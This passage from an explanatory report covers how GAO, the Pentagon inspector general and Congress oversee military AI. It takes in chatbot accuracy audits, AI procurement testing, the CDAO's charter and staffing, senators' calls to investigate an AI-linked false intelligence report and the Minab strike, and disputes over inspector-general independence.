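GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. Both were still open in late October, and GAO had set no completion date.

A charter would be easy to write and would make another long gap less likely. Filling the vacancies would be harder, because officials had already told GAO they didn't expect to do so soon. Neither recommendation would require anyone to measure a chatbot's accuracy.

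GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The Pentagon's slow response to one of them may explain why GAO turned to Congress. In December 2023, GAO recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, and in August 2024 it said it needed more money and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026. By September 2025, it had sent GAO no further information.

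The Pentagon has acted on some recommendations. After a 2022 audit, the CDAO set up a yearly review of whether the department's AI strategy needed updating, which satisfied GAO. But that was a procedural change, much like writing a charter, whereas hiring specialists costs money and takes longer.

An audit could also measure errors directly. If GAO drew 300 real chatbot answers at random and compared each with its sources, at half an hour apiece, one auditor working six hours a day could finish in 25 working days. If 15 answers contained a serious error, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 8%. Even that wide range would give Congress more information about accuracy than anything the Pentagon has published. GAO would need access to the conversations and people who know the subject well enough to judge them. No committee appears to have asked it for such a test.

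### What GAO found about testing AI purchases

GAO's April 2026 study of AI purchases came closer to addressing testing. GAO examined 13 purchases in detail, four of them by the Pentagon, including the Air Force's early chatbot, NIPRGPT, and Maven. GAO did not report how often NIPRGPT's answers were wrong.

Officials at all five agencies in the study had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal tests did not yet exist because AI services vary so much. The Pentagon can still test a specific chatbot on a specific task.

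Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then found that they couldn't hold suppliers accountable for the work because the contracts didn't define good performance. They have been adding performance requirements to later contracts, and they gave several companies small contracts to try out the companies' products before making larger commitments.

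In July 2025, the Pentagon made deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI using a type of agreement that is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Such agreements can attract companies that don't usually work for the government. But GAO has found that they can reduce accountability and transparency, because officials have to decide for themselves which protections to include.

None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI. The clearest example comes from a civilian agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, where staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had difficulty distinguishing types of dwellings. They told the supplier but kept no record, so colleagues using the same contract might not have known about the problem. An analyst using software to identify buildings for a military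 target list would want this kind of warning.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon require officials to collect such lessons, including useful contract clauses, and share them with other agencies. The Pentagon agreed. Its 2022 Responsible AI plan had already called for a similar project, a purchasing toolkit with standard contract language on testing and monitoring, but the toolkit was still under development in September 2025.

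### The inspector general's evaluation of the CDAO

A year before GenAI.mil opened, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the CDAO's basic policies were overdue. Its charter, due on June 1, 2022, was still a draft two years later. The CDAO had absorbed four older organizations, and more than 60 official documents still assigned duties to them. The draft policies replaced or canceled only six of those documents.

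The delay led the CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer to disagree about what counted as "digital infrastructure", and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. Such confusion can leave a chatbot untested if each office thinks the other is responsible for testing it, but the evaluation did not examine any chatbot.

The inspector general originally planned to also examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI. Investigators dropped that part to focus on the missing policies and said they would consider a separate evaluation later. They don't appear to have published one, even though buying AI gives the Pentagon a chance to demand evidence of its accuracy.

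The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the two recommendations. It supplied a finished plan for implementing the department's AI strategy, so the inspector general closed the first recommendation. The second, to complete the charter and a companion policy, was still open when the evaluation came out in November 2024. The Pentagon has since issued the charter, which GAO's October report cites.

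By then the office's place in the department had changed again. In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the CDAO under the research chief, a change that supporters expected to get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, thought the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority", in a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025). The rapid spread of GenAI.mil suggests that he was wrong about adoption, but the vacancies in the Responsible AI Division suggest that oversight may indeed have been a low priority.

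### The request to investigate the ship and Minab cases

Within days of CNN's report on the Chinese ship, three senior Democrats wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate both the ship incident and the Minab strike. The three were Mark Warner, who leads the Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee; Jack Reed, who leads them on the Armed Services Committee; and Chris Coons, who leads them on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon.

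The choice of recipients makes sense because Hegseth can restrict the Pentagon inspector general's work, and Clayton has a similar power over the intelligence agencies' inspector general. An investigator with full access could find out which chatbot the analyst used, whether the analyst opened the intercepts, and what prompted officials to check the report. In the Minab case, an investigator could find out whether Central Command vetted the school as a target and which part of Maven recommended it.

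The senators also asked whether there had been other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting that the public hadn't heard about, according to IANS. This could be the most valuable part of the inquiry, because CNN's sources mentioned earlier mistakes without saying how many. But the request might not cover a false intelligence report that had no connection to a targeting decision.

The senators set one unrealistic standard in their letter when they wrote that good professional practice "should ensure that no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No staff of human analysts avoids all errors either. Investigators would do better to ask whether someone checked each important claim against the original evidence.

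As of early December 2026, no inspector general appears to have publicly announced an inquiry into either incident. One could be under way in secret, since much of the evidence is classified. The closest known work began in June, before the letter, when the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development started a comprehensive review of the war with Iran (Brest, 2026, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*). That review could cover the Minab strike and perhaps the planned boarding, but there is no public sign that it will examine AI.

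In May 2026, the Pentagon inspector general's notice *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* announced a review of whether forces operating around Latin America had followed the six phases of the official targeting process. A similar evaluation of Central Command would be useful, but it might miss the main problem in Minab. Staff can complete every required step and still strike a school if the database is wrong and the step that might have caught the error is optional.

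An earlier request got a much faster public response. In March 2025, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, joined Reed in asking for an inquiry into military secrets that officials had shared on the messaging app Signal (Shane, *Senators request inquiry into military secrets shared on Signal app*, 2025). The inspector general opened one about a week later (Shane, *Watchdog to investigate Hegseth's sharing of airstrike info on Signal*, 2025). No Republican signed the letter about AI. If Warner, Reed and Coons keep their committee posts in January, they will become chairmen under the new Democratic majority, and a second request would be harder to ignore.

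### The inspector general's independence

An inspector general with full legal access may still avoid embarrassing the secretary for fear of dismissal. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and those of other departments (Shane, 2025, *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*). That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons, but the judge did not reinstate anyone.

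The office still investigated Hegseth's own conduct. Its December 2025 report on the Signal messages concluded that he had broken department rules by sending sensitive information over the app from a personal phone. This is good evidence that the office could still criticize a sitting secretary, at least under the acting inspector general who then led it. The inquiry also showed how much investigators depend on cooperation. Hegseth declined an interview. A Pentagon lawyer offered additional context but no documents to support it, so the DoD Inspector General (2025) could not verify the information and left it out of the main findings.

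On September 30, 2025, during that inquiry, Hegseth told senior officers that the inspector general's office had been "weaponized" and ordered changes to investigations of misconduct. Investigators now have seven working days to assess whether a complaint is credible. They must update the person under investigation every 14 days and include their next steps. They generally can't pursue a complaint filed more than a year after the event unless there is "new compelling evidence". Promotions usually continue during an investigation.

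Hegseth presented the changes as a way to make investigations faster and fairer. Slow investigations are a real problem, since a long inquiry can damage the career of an officer who did nothing wrong. But Robert Garcia and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on the House oversight and armed services committees, argued that regular updates would make it easier to retaliate against witnesses or destroy evidence. In their November letter, published by House Oversight Democrats (2025), they also objected that the order threatened people who make "frivolous" complaints but did not define the word. Lawmakers from both parties feared that the changes would discourage whistleblowers, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025).

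Republican criticism has continued under the current inspector general, Platte Moring. In June 2026, Senator Charles Grassley accused Moring's office of taking positions "antithetical to the purpose and spirit of Inspectors General" in its answers about an old cloud-computing contract. He complained that the office had in effect told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the matter was none of its business (Grassley 2026). The dispute, which is not about chatbots, suggests that committees may have trouble getting answers from the inspector general as well as from the Pentagon.

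The 2025 rules apply to complaints about individuals, so they wouldn't directly limit an evaluation of how the military uses AI, but they could reduce the number of tips that lead to one. A reviewer who knew that a superior had ignored warnings about a chatbot might hesitate to complain if investigators had to tell the superior what they planned to do next, perhaps before they had secured the chat records. The ship incident was in the spring of 2026, so anyone who wants to report misconduct in that case has until the spring of 2027, unless new evidence appears.
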